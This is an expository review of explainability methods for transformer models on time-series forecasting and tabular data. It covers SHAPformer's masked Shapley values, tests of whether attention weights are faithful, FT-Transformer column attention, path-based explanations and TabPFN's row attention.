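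In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) presented SHAPformer, a transformer that can forecast from any subset of its inputs. They tested it on electricity demand (load), using one week of hourly readings to predict the load in each hour of the next week. SHAPformer also receives covariates, which are other series that may affect the load, such as the temperature, the hour of the day and public holidays. The covariates cover both weeks, with recorded weather used in place of a forecast for the second.

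### What to put in place of a missing value

The simplest option is to replace a missing input with a fixed baseline value. Engineers usually rescale a time series so that its mean is zero, so a zero represents an average load rather than a missing one. The explanation then covers only the difference from the average. For holidays, the natural baseline is an ordinary day, but then every ordinary day gets an attribution of zero, even if the model raised its forecast because there was no holiday. The day of the week has no neutral value, and setting every day to Monday would give the model a week that never occurs.

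The other common option is to fill the gap with values from other records. The Permutation Explainer, a standard algorithm for estimating Shapley values, does this for each value independently. Monday midnight can then be followed by Friday noon, or a winter day can reach 30 °C. Such inputs do not appear in the training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary. The procedure is also slow. SHAPformer's input for the German grid contains 2,184 values. One explanation takes 4,368,000 runs of the model if the values are added in ten random orders, each used forwards and backwards, with 100 samples per step.

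Hertel and colleagues wrote a more careful version, the Custom Masker, for comparison. It replaces a whole day of load with 24 consecutive readings from the training data and shifts all the weekdays or hours by the same amount, which keeps them in order. This cuts the number of runs to 26,000. Parts of the input can still be inconsistent with each other, for example when a summer temperature curve is placed in December.

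Choosing a baseline is also hard inside the network. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) discusses applying integrated gradients to attention weights, using a head with all its weights set to zero as the baseline. In a standard transformer, the other heads and the skip connections still pass information forward, so the output at this baseline may already favour one answer. If it does, the attributions measure the change from that output rather than from a neutral one.

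### How SHAPformer hides its inputs

SHAPformer takes attention manipulation from AtMan but sets a hidden item's attention scores to minus infinity instead of multiplying them by 0.1. The item then gets a weight of exactly zero, which avoids AtMan's problem with negative scores.

The masking happens in two places:

- **Variables.** Each hour is one token. A small attention step builds the token from the hour's separate values, such as temperature and weekday. Masking the temperature in this step removes it from every hour.
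- **Days.** An encoder processes the past week, and a decoder produces the forecast for the next one. To hide a past day, SHAPformer masks its 24 tokens in the encoder's self-attention and in the cross-attention from the decoder. Skip connections still carry the hidden tokens through the encoder, but no other token can draw on them, so their content never reaches the forecast.

Hiding a day's load also hides that day's temperature and calendar values, because they share the same tokens. Hertel and colleagues assume that this hardly matters because a past day's covariates mainly provide context for its load.

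In every training example for SHAPformer, each covariate and each past day has a 50% chance of being hidden. Missing inputs are therefore normal for SHAPformer, whereas the models that AtMan explained had never been trained with suppressed tokens. Six covariates and seven days make 13 inputs that can be hidden, so if the choices are independent, only one in 2¹³ = 8,192 examples is complete on average.

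Training also determines how SHAPformer handles a hidden input. The model learns by minimising the squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome given the visible inputs. If the temperature is hidden in a January week, the best forecast is the average outcome over the temperatures that are likely in such a week, so no one has to choose a baseline temperature.

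### From forecasts to Shapley values

For a set V of n feature groups, let f(S) be the forecast when only the groups in S are visible. The Shapley value of group i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ V∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

The factor in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the groups in S come before i, so the formula averages over every order in which the groups could be added.

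Suppose the only two groups are load and temperature. The forecast is 0 with no input, 6 with load alone, 2 with temperature alone and 10 with both. Load adds 6 if it comes first and 10 − 2 = 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Temperature adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 10, the full change in the forecast from having both inputs. Removing each group once from the complete input would give 8 for load and 4 for temperature. These sum to 12, which is too much because both count the extra 2 that comes from combining the groups.

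Shapley values also handle redundancy, which caused AtMan to miss repeated evidence in film reviews. Suppose two past days carry the same information, so the forecast is 6 with either day or both, and 0 with neither. Removing just one day changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each day zero, whereas Shapley values give each day 3.

SHAPformer runs all 8,192 subsets, so its values are exact for the chosen groups. A plain Shapley calculation would treat the week's load as seven separate groups and each covariate as one, so SHAPformer uses a variant called Owen values, which first treats the load as a single group and then divides its share among the seven days.

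### Accuracy and speed

Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with a plain transformer of the same design, trained without masking. The forecast error in the table is the root mean squared error for the grid of TransnetBW, an operator in south-west Germany.

| Model and explanation method | Forecast error, grid data | Time per explanation, grid data | Time per explanation, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
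| Plain transformer, Permutation Explainer | 263.1 MW | 484.34 s | 1,124.16 s |
| Plain transformer, Custom Masker | 263.1 MW | 3.54 s | 7.84 s |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 MW | 0.60 s | 21.90 s |

SHAPformer loses little accuracy compared with the plain transformer, even though its training almost never included the complete input. Its error is about 1% higher. Its mean absolute error is 3% higher (203.3 against 197.3 MW), which is still less than the variation between training runs. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had a root mean squared error of 387.0 MW.

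On the grid data, most of the gain in speed comes from grouping. The Custom Masker is 137 times as fast as the Permutation Explainer, and SHAPformer is about six times as fast as the Custom Masker. On the synthetic data, SHAPformer takes almost three times as long as the Custom Masker. One extra covariate doubles the number of subsets to 16,384, and the best-performing version of SHAPformer there is also larger, with vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. The Custom Masker needs more runs, 28,000, but it runs the plain transformer, which uses vectors of only 64 numbers for this data.

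Training SHAPformer took about twelve times as long as training the plain transformer on the synthetic data and thirteen times as long on the grid data, so it is worthwhile only for someone who needs many explanations.

A more serious limit is that every additional group doubles the number of runs. If the time per run stayed the same, an explanation that takes 0.60 seconds with 13 groups would take over a minute with 20 and almost 22 hours with 30. Computing a separate value for each of the 168 past hours is therefore infeasible, so SHAPformer can show that last Tuesday raised the forecast but not which hour of Tuesday did. Hertel and colleagues suggest evaluating only a sample of the subsets when there are more groups, which would make the values approximate again.

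### Tests on synthetic and real load

To check the explanations, Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 artificial series from known rules. The load follows a daily curve that flattens at weekends and on holidays. The month shifts it slightly, the temperature scales it, and two noise covariates have no effect. The researchers applied SHAP to the rules themselves to obtain the true importances. Whenever SHAP left out an input, they drew 1,000 values for it that were consistent with the remaining inputs.

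SHAPformer's importances were close to the true ones, and it assigned almost no importance to the noise covariates. But it underestimated the month's importance, probably because the month's effect is about as small as the random noise in the load. The Permutation Explainer and the Custom Masker were less accurate than SHAPformer for the past load, the hour and the weekday.

The comparison favours SHAPformer in two ways. First, the reference uses Shapley values in which missing inputs take values that fit the rest, and SHAPformer's training approximates the same quantity. The test therefore shows that SHAPformer estimates these Shapley values well, but not that they are the right explanation. Second, the other two methods explained the plain transformer, which may have learned to rely on different inputs. If it did, a faithful explanation of it should differ from the reference.

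The German grid data has no true importances to compare with, so Hertel and colleagues checked those explanations against what experts know about electricity use. In SHAPformer's explanations, past load matters most, followed by the weekday and the hour. Month, temperature and holidays matter less, and rain hardly matters. Cold days raise the forecast, and weekends and holidays lower it.

A less expected result came from a forecast for late December, where the month strongly lowered the predicted load and the holiday covariate raised it on working days. SHAPformer had apparently learned to treat low load as the default in December and working days as the exception. An attention map could not have shown this, because it does not show whether an input raises or lowers the forecast.

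### Explaining a model that already exists

The explanations of the plain transformer ranked the hour and the weekday as most important and gave the past load much less importance than SHAPformer's explanations did, although the two models forecast almost equally well. Training with masks may have changed what the model relies on, or the difference may come from the explanation methods. Running the Permutation Explainer on SHAPformer would have helped separate these causes, but Hertel and colleagues used it only on the plain transformer. Either way, a grid operator cannot use SHAPformer to explain an existing forecasting model. The operator would have to train a new model, and the explanation would describe the new model.

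In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, the same group (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem for some existing models. They used forecasting models that other developers had pretrained on large collections of data. These models accept histories of any length and any set of covariates, so the researchers could withhold inputs. Chronos-2, a transformer, also marks gaps in the middle of a series with a special token that distinguishes them from real zeros. Four periods of past load and three covariates give only 2⁷ = 128 subsets. An explanation took 5.12 seconds for Chronos-2 and 366.84 seconds for TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tables. Without any training on the grid's data, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 156.2 MW for the next 24 hours, compared with 150.2 MW for a transformer trained on almost nine years of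 that data.

The explanations helped show why Chronos-2 predicted too little load for 7 January, the day after a public holiday. The holiday covariate correctly raised the forecast for the return to work, but the previous day's low load pulled it down.

The models cannot forecast without any input, so the empty subset still needs a baseline. For Chronos-2, the baseline is the mean load of the previous 48 weeks. It affects every attribution because the Shapley formula gives the step from no input to one input a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of input groups. With seven groups, a baseline 70 MW higher would lower each group's value by 10 MW.

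Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. TimesFM-3 would normally fill gaps with zeros or interpolate across them, which leaks hidden information, so they passed the hidden positions to the model's internal mask instead. TiRex-2 is a recurrent network, so the method no longer depends on attention, but it does need a model that can work with incomplete input.

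Kreusel and colleagues used the values to find out why some ways of encoding the calendar worked badly. In one version, the models received two load profiles, one by weekday and one for holidays. On a holiday in a Madrid traffic dataset, the holiday profile lowered the forecasts of three models. In the fourth, TiRex-2, the effects of the two profiles almost cancelled out, and the forecast was too high.

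Another option is to train a model to produce the explanation along with the prediction. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) does this for classification. The model's explanations were about as faithful as those of TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences. They scored 0.688 for faithfulness against TimeSHAP's 0.650 on a dataset of human activities, and 0.369 against 0.378 on a dataset of brain signals.

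### Reading the attention weights instead

Attention weights require no extra computation, and developers of time series models still display them, sometimes with reservations. *TSRM* (2025) highlights the most attended parts of a series but warns that this is not evidence of true explainability.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, tested whether the highlighted points are at least useful. They combined the attention weights of all heads and layers by sum or maximum, removed the points with little attention and trained a new classifier on the rest. Across 37 datasets, the new classifiers performed about as well on average as the originals. The usual deletion test removes the most attended points, but they removed the least attended because a model may be able to recover a deleted reading from its neighbours,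 which would make an important point look unimportant.

This shows that the remaining points contain enough information for the task, but not that the original classifier relied on them, since the new one could learn to use whatever was left. Many of the classifiers were also weak. Only 38 of the 170 runs exceeded 75% accuracy on the experiment's simplified data.

*CVTA* (2026) reports a more direct test on a model that predicts hospital measurements. The model has a single attention layer and takes in each variable as a short summary of its latest readings. Removing the three most attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while removing the three least attended changed it by only about 0.00001. The paper concludes that the attention weights are faithful.

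The arithmetic of attention nearly guarantees this result. In one prediction of a patient's lactate level, the top three variables held about half of the total weight. Removing half the weight from an average usually changes it much more than removing items with almost no weight. Still, a single layer is the best case for reading attention, because each weight applies to one variable rather than to a mixture of variables from earlier layers.

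The Temporal Fusion Transformer, an older forecasting model, has a separate layer that learns a weight for each variable. The model produces one set of weights for past inputs and another for future ones. In Hertel and colleagues' synthetic test, neither set resembled the true importances.

### Direct and mediated effects

Most time series are autocorrelated, so each value resembles the ones before it. Yesterday's load may therefore seem important even when a model uses only today's, because yesterday's load predicts today's. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that an explanation should separate this mediated effect from a direct one, and that common attribution methods fail to do so.

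The paper uses a series with two past values, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ = δx₁ plus noise. It applies each method to three simple models:

- Model 1 is f₁ = βx₂. It ignores x₁, so the attribution of x₁ should be zero.
- Model 2 is f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁. It uses x₁ directly, so the attribution should be above zero.
- Model 3 is f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), on data without noise. The bracket is then always zero, so on real data this model gives the same forecasts as model 1. According to the paper, the attribution of x₁ should again be zero.

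The table shows the attribution of x₁.

| Method | Model 1 (should be 0) | Model 2 (should be above 0) | Model 3 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

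The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and integrated gradients handle the mediated effect in model 1 correctly but fail on model 3, because they test combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur in the data. FIT and WinIT replace missing values with realistic ones and get models 1 and 3 right, but they miss the direct effect in model 2. Dynamask gets all three right only because the paper counts any value above zero as an effect, and the same rule makes a value of 0.01 an error for TS-MULE.

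The paper also offers a proof that SHAP confuses the two kinds of effect, whether missing values are sampled independently of the other inputs or sampled to fit them. Its own experiment contradicts this for independent sampling, since KernelSHAP gives x₁ exactly zero in model 1. The argument does hold when missing values are sampled to fit the other inputs, which is the version of SHAP that SHAPformer's training approximates.

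The paper did not test SHAPformer, but a small example shows what to expect. Suppose loads are measured as differences from the mean, and each day's load is on average 0.8 times the previous day's. The best forecast for tomorrow is then 0.8 times today's load. Yesterday's value was 12.5 and today's is 10. A model trained with masks forecasts 0.8 × 10 = 8 whenever today's value is visible, with or without yesterday's. With only yesterday's visible, it forecasts 0.8 × 0.8 × 12.5 = 8, and with neither it forecasts 0. Each day therefore gets a Shapley value of 4, although yesterday's load does not change the forecast when today's is visible. KernelSHAP, applied to a model that always reads today's value, would give 0 to yesterday and 8 to today.

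Hertel and colleagues claim that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. They want correlated inputs to share the credit, and by that standard 4 and 4 is correct, because both days carry the information. The values are also true to the model in that they follow exactly from its forecasts with inputs hidden. But most of those forecasts come from incomplete inputs that the model never receives in normal use. The 4 for yesterday would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether a faulty reading from that day spoiled the forecast, since changing the reading would have made no difference.

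The paper's stricter standard has its own drawback, because it credits an input only if that input still matters once all the others are known. In the data for model 3, x₁ and x₂ completely determine each other, so neither adds anything once the other is known. Applied consistently, the standard would give both a score of zero, even though the forecast depends only on them.

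## Tables: attention between columns as a measure of feature importance

People already think of tables in terms of columns, so developers often treat the attention a column receives as a measure of its importance. This worked well in one test on real tables, but in another, which used artificial tables and examined a different question, attention did no better than chance.

### From columns to tokens

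Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced FT-Transformer, which has become a standard model for this kind of research. It gives every column j its own learned vectors b_j and W_j. If the column holds a number x_j, its token is

T_j = b_j + x_j · W_j

If b = (1, 0) and W = (0.5, −1) for the age column, a person whose rescaled age is 2 gets the token (2, −2). For a column of categories, such as colours, the model learns one vector per category and adds the matching one to b_j. The vector b_j helps the model distinguish columns. Without it, every numerical column with a rescaled value of zero would produce the same token of zeros. The model then adds a CLS token, runs its attention layers and computes the prediction from the final CLS vector alone.

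Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) note in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* that tabular transformers do without position vectors because columns have no natural order. Tables also lack the repetition found in text and images, since a row has one age and one income. Because the same columns appear in every row, it is meaningful to average attention over thousands of rows, whereas averaging the attention to the fourth word of thousands of sentences would be uninformative.

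Some models apply attention to only part of the table. *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* (Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke, 2023) describes how TabTransformer passes only the categorical columns through its attention layers, then joins the numerical columns to the result. Its attention weights therefore cannot show whether a numerical column mattered. This is a large gap, because ten of the eleven datasets on which Gorishniy and colleagues compared models have only numerical columns.

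### Ranking columns by the attention of the CLS token

Gorishniy and colleagues tested a very simple measure of importance. They took the attention weights from the CLS token to each column and averaged them over all heads and layers, then over all rows. If p_ihl is the set of weights for row i in head h of layer l, the importances are

p = (1/n) Σ_i [ 1/(H · L) · Σ_h,l p_ihl ]

where n is the number of rows, H the number of heads and L the number of layers.

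Their reference was permutation importance, which shuffles one column's values between rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation and did the same for integrated gradients. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Columns | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Helena | 27 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
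| Jannis | 54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ALOI | 128 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Year | 90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft | 136 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Attention agrees better with the reference than integrated gradients does on five of the eight datasets, and its average is 0.84 against 0.74. Gorishniy and colleagues conclude only that the two perform similarly, and they recommend attention because it needs just one ordinary run per row.

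These correlations are far higher than the ones Jain and Wallace found for text, but they are for a global ranking averaged over the whole dataset, not for explanations of single predictions. A credit model might rely on income for most applicants and on a recent bankruptcy for the few who have one. Bankruptcy would then rank low overall, even though it decided the prediction for the people most likely to ask for an explanation. The method computes weights for each row as an intermediate step, but the test compared only the averages. It also left out Adult, the only dataset with categorical columns.

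*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) added up the attention that each column received in an FT-Transformer trained on BAF, a bank account fraud dataset. The totals picked out significant columns, but the attention weights were spread densely over the whole matrix and gave little insight into how the columns depended on each other.

Neither attention nor permutation importance shows whether a high income raised or lowered the prediction. Thielmann and colleagues get the direction from a different part of the network. Their model, NAMformer, gives each column's token to a small network of its own before any attention takes place, and adds up the results:

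prediction = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(column j) + G(all columns)

Here β₀ is a constant, f_j is the small network for column j, and G is the transformer. For some kinds of target, a further function converts the sum into the prediction. A plot of f_j shows how the prediction rises or falls with the value of column j. Training randomly drops whole terms of the sum, so each small network must learn to predict the outcome by itself. The model predicts about as well as FT-Transformer, but the plots leave out G's contribution, which contains the interactions between columns.

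### The most probable path through the layers

Averaging attention over heads and layers hides the path a column's information takes through the model. Treviño Gavito and colleagues tried to recover that path in three stages for individual predictions.

The columns were first sorted into groups by meaning, and a trained matrix turned each group into one token. For a dataset on forest cover, where the model predicts the main type of tree on a patch of land, the five groups were general terrain (elevation, slope and the direction the slope faces); distances to water, roads and fire points; shade at three times of day; wilderness area; and soil type. Grouping keeps the importance of a concept from being diluted over many columns, such as the 40 yes-or-no columns for soil type.

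They then trained an ordinary transformer, the teacher, with two layers of four heads each, and used its predictions to train a student with four layers of one head each, a process called distillation. The student has a single attention matrix per layer, which avoids the choice of how to combine heads. Its training loss also includes a term that, as printed, rewards spreading attention more evenly over the groups. They chose the term's strength for accuracy, but it directly affects the attention weights used as the explanation.

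Finally, they treated the student as a graph with one node per group in each layer. They scored each path from the input to the last layer by multiplying the attention weights along it, and took the group where the highest-scoring path starts as the explanation. Removing that starting node and searching again gives the second-best group.

Here is an example with two groups and two layers. Each row shows how strongly one group draws on the others.

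| | Soil, layer 1 | Distances, layer 1 | Soil, layer 2 | Distances, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil draws on | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Distances draws on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In layer 1, the distances token takes 0.9 of its new content from soil. In layer 2, it takes 0.8 from itself. The path from soil through both layers scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The best path that starts at distances scores only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so soil is the explanation. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding procedure, finds the best path without listing every path by minimizing the sum of −ln(weight), which here is 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328.

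The result depends on the direction of the arrows. The formula in the paper reverses the two indices of each weight, so it follows attention from each token to the one it draws on. In this example, the result would then be distances, with a score of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The reversed order may be only a notation error.

The method also leaves out the skip connections. If each layer's matrix is averaged with the identity matrix, as in rollout, the best path from soil scores 0.52 and the best from distances 0.495, so the clear gap between them almost disappears. The score also doesn't measure how much the classifier uses the group where the path ends. And because it counts only one path, a group whose information arrives by several moderately strong paths can rank below a group with one strong path.

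Rollout accounts for skip connections by averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix, which has a weakness that may matter more for tables than for text. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, checked whether the two tokens whose attention differs most each give themselves at least as much attention as they get from the other. If they do, the averaging reinforces the difference between them. Excluding special tokens, the condition held for essentially every input and layer in the image model DINOv2 and the text model RoBERTa. In FT-Transformer, it held in only 11% to 44% of cases on two standard tables.

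When the condition fails, part of the difference cancels out. In the extreme case, two columns give all their weight to each other, so their rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Averaging with the identity matrix turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5), which makes the columns indistinguishable in rollout. Rola did not test explanations, and most failures are probably much smaller than this. But the size of a single weight limits the cancellation, so it can be larger in tables with few columns, where single weights tend to be larger.

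### Agreement with gradients and SHAP

Treviño Gavito and colleagues compared their paths with the student's last-layer attention, the gradients of the student's loss, and SHAP. They also averaged the teacher's attention heads and then searched for the best path in the teacher.

On the forest data, all the methods identified terrain and distances as important in every class, though with somewhat different emphasis. Path search and last-layer attention also gave soil type high importance. On the network connection data, where the model has to recognise attacks, every method except the one that averages heads most often selected recent traffic for one class. For another class, however, path search selected connection content and host statistics, gradients selected host statistics, and SHAP selected traffic.

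To measure agreement row by row, the researchers used each method to select two groups and counted how often two methods had at least one group in common. The path method's average overlap with every other method was above 75%, and above 92% when they used each method's most frequent choice over repeated trainings.

The first figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because two methods that each picked two of the five forest groups at random would share at least one in 70% of cases. For the four groups in the network data, the chance rate is 83%. The second figure is clearly better than chance, but gradients and SHAP tended to select the same one or two groups for most rows. Methods that usually favour the same groups can overlap often without agreeing on what is special about a particular row.

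The explanations from averaged heads agreed least with the others and, on the forest data, hardly changed from one class to another. Treviño Gavito and colleagues attribute this to information lost in the averaging, which is plausible. If one head draws only on soil and another only on distances, their average is an even split that describes neither. But this was also the only method applied to the teacher, while all the others explained the student, a different network with twice as many layers. A path search through the teacher's separate heads would have helped to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the network. Averaging heads can evidently still be useful for some purposes, since Gorishniy and colleagues also average them in their global ranking.

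Using a student also limits what the explanation is about. The student's F1 was 0.969 on the forest data, compared with 0.976 for the teacher, and 0.887 on the network data, compared with 0.908. Even a student that copied every prediction could use different columns to make those predictions, so its paths do not explain the teacher. A company would have to deploy the student itself for the explanation to describe the model that makes the decisions.

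Treviño Gavito and colleagues say they aim for a plausible explanation, not necessarily a faithful one, and their main check fits that aim. In the forest data, one class occurs only on soil types numbered 0 to 9, and another never occurs on types below 9. Only path search and last-layer attention picked up soil type, which the researchers count in favour of these methods. This shows that soil type is useful for telling the classes apart, but the student model may have used elevation instead.

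### Recovering known interactions

A full attention matrix also contains the weights between columns, and developers often present these weights as interactions. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, using artificial data for which they knew which columns were related.

The researchers generated six datasets, each with nine input columns and one target. In each dataset, a graph connects two columns if they still depend on each other once all the other columns are known. The relations are linear in three datasets and curved in the other three. The researchers trained FT-Transformer to predict the target and averaged its attention over test rows, heads and layers, with the CLS token standing for the target. They ignored each column's attention to itself and divided each row of the matrix by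 its highest value, so that a column could have strong links to several others.

The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a connected pair has a higher value than an unconnected one. Random values would give 0.5. For comparison, the table includes BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find such graphs. Both methods used 4,000 training rows.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | BDgraph |
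|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Linear 2 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Linear 3 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Curved 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Curved 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Curved 3 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Dubbeldam and colleagues summarise FT-Transformer's result as about 0.5, which is right on average, but results on the curved datasets vary more. On one of them, attention recovered the graph better than BDgraph did, and on another, connected pairs tended to receive less attention than unconnected ones. With only 45 pairs per graph, even a ranking unrelated to the graph can score some distance from 0.5. Three other models that learn relations between columns did little better overall, and training on up to 100,000 rows did not help. Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these learned interactions as explanations.

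There is good evidence against reading an attention matrix as a map of the data, but it does not show that the matrix misrepresents the model. FT-Transformer learns only to predict the target, and in the linear datasets the best prediction is a weighted sum of the columns directly connected to the target. Once the input values are known, the relations between input columns make no difference to that prediction. Of the 45 pairs in the test, 36 are pairs of inputs, so a model could ignore the relations in all 36 and still predict well.

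The predictions support this reading. Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained versions of the model that allowed attention only between connected columns. On the second linear dataset, this restriction raised the share of variance that FT-Transformer explained from 0.287 to 0.301 with 1,000 training rows. With 4,000 rows, there was no gain (0.307 without the restriction and 0.306 with it).

It also explains how attention could do so well in the 2021 test. Gorishniy and colleagues used only the weights from the CLS token, which reflect what the prediction draws on, whereas most of the weights in the later test reflect how the columns relate to each other.

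### Correlated columns

When two columns carry the same information, several feature rankings can be equally right. Suppose the target equals 2x₁ + 1.5z, where x₁ and z are independent and each has a variance of 1, and the table also contains x₂, an exact copy of x₁. The three models below make identical predictions on every row, but shuffling a column raises their mean squared error by different amounts.

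| Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ | Importance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 1.5z | 8 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2x₂ + 1.5z | 0 | 8 | 4.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ + 1.5z | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

Each row of the table accurately describes its own model. In the third model, z rises to first place only because the model splits its reliance between the other two columns. The split even reduces their combined importance from 8 to 4, since the error grows with the square of the change. A low permutation importance may therefore mean that a column is useless or that it has a good substitute.

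Attention has the same ambiguity. If a head has learned the same value vector for x₁ and x₂, its output depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.3 and 0.3. A short table usually determines its attention weights uniquely, but this case is an exception. The split the model learns can depend on its random initialization.

Treviño Gavito and colleagues raise this problem for their groups. If two groups were perfectly correlated, a method could select either at random. They trained several students from the same teacher and checked how often the students agreed on the explanation for a row. The results for the single best group were inconclusive. With two groups per explanation, agreement averaged over 60%, so retraining changed many explanations.

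Grouping correlated columns helps, provided that columns in different groups are not correlated with each other. For one forest patch, the attention methods identified soil type as most important, SHAP identified terrain, and gradients identified distances. Soil type and elevation are probably related in mountainous areas, so the methods may disagree partly because either feature can substitute for the other.

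NAMformer handles correlated columns differently because each of its small networks learns to predict the outcome on its own. Each network's curve therefore approximates the average outcome for each value of its column. In the example, x₁ and x₂ would both get the full curve. A column with no influence on the target would get it too, if it were a close enough copy of a column that had some. The curves are useful for someone who wants to know what a column's value indicates about the outcome, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if that value changed.

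### Attention manipulation on tables

A direct test would suppress attention to one column at a time, as AtMan does with words, and check the resulting ranking. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test on FT-Transformer or a similar model, but found some related experiments.

The closest work is *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models pretrained on many tables. It multiplies the messages from one column's token by the same factor for every receiving token and every head, then measures how the slope of the prediction along that column changes. This shows how the model arrives at a column's general effect, but not which column decided one prediction.

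In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads instead of columns from TransTab, a tabular transformer with 48 heads, and tested it on 40 public datasets. They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss and taking the absolute value, then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved accuracy best in 116 of 160 comparisons, and removing the highest-scoring first reduced it most. The important heads were scattered over the layers and differed between datasets. A plain average over heads therefore gives equal weight to heads that barely affect the result, and heads selected on one table may not suit another. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) also switches off whole heads, in a model that reads a table together with its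 training rows.

Suppressing columns would take little compute, since a table with twenty columns needs only twenty extra runs of the model per prediction. Deciding which columns to suppress together is harder. AtMan's grouping by similar embeddings is unreliable here, because FT-Transformer learns separate vectors for every column. Correlations between columns in the table would be a better guide.

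## Tables read together with their training rows: TabPFN

Unlike FT-Transformer, TabPFN does not have to be retrained for every new table. Its developers trained it once, on more than 100 million artificial tables, and its weights stay fixed. The user supplies the labelled rows of their own table together with the row to predict, and the model returns a prediction in one run. This is called in-context learning, and it resembles giving a language model worked examples in the prompt.

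### Attention between columns and between rows

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) introduced TabPFN version 2, which gives every table cell its own internal vector. Suppose the columns are age and blood pressure, the label is "ill" or "healthy", and the last row is a new patient whose label cell contains a placeholder. In each layer, every cell first draws on the other cells in its row (attention between columns), then on cells in the same column of other rows (attention between rows). After the last layer, the model predicts the new patient's label from the vector of that patient's label cell.

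Attention between columns might therefore show which features influenced a prediction, as in FT-Transformer, and attention between rows might show which training rows did. A bank could then tell an applicant which earlier customers the decision was based on.

### Training rows as votes

Attention between rows has passed the more direct test. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined TabPFN version 2 on 49 classification datasets. At layer 9 (the tenth of twelve, counting from zero), the attention weights suddenly concentrate on a handful of training rows. They treated these weights as votes for the rows' labels. If a new patient's weights are 0.6 and 0.1 on two ill patients and 0.3 on a healthy one, the vote gives a 70% probability of illness.

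The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own, from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. As a classifier, the vote had an accuracy of 0.804, compared with 0.854 for the full model. When the researchers made all the weights at layer 9 equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the level of always guessing the most common class, so the predictions depend on this attention pattern.

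That does not show that the row with the highest weight had the most influence on a particular prediction. Equalising the weights changes every row's influence at once, and by layer 9 each training row's tokens contain information from other rows. A stricter test would remove one training row at a time and compare the change in the prediction with that row's weight.

*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) used this leave-one-out reference on 38 datasets, but with two other tabular models and without testing attention. Its method fits a simple linear classifier to the model's internal vectors and calculates how much each training row affects that classifier. On one of the models, TabICLv2, scores based on a row's influence on its own label had a rank correlation of 0.67 with leave-one-out. Scores based on influence on other rows are closer to what is needed to explain a new prediction,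 but their correlation was only 0.33.

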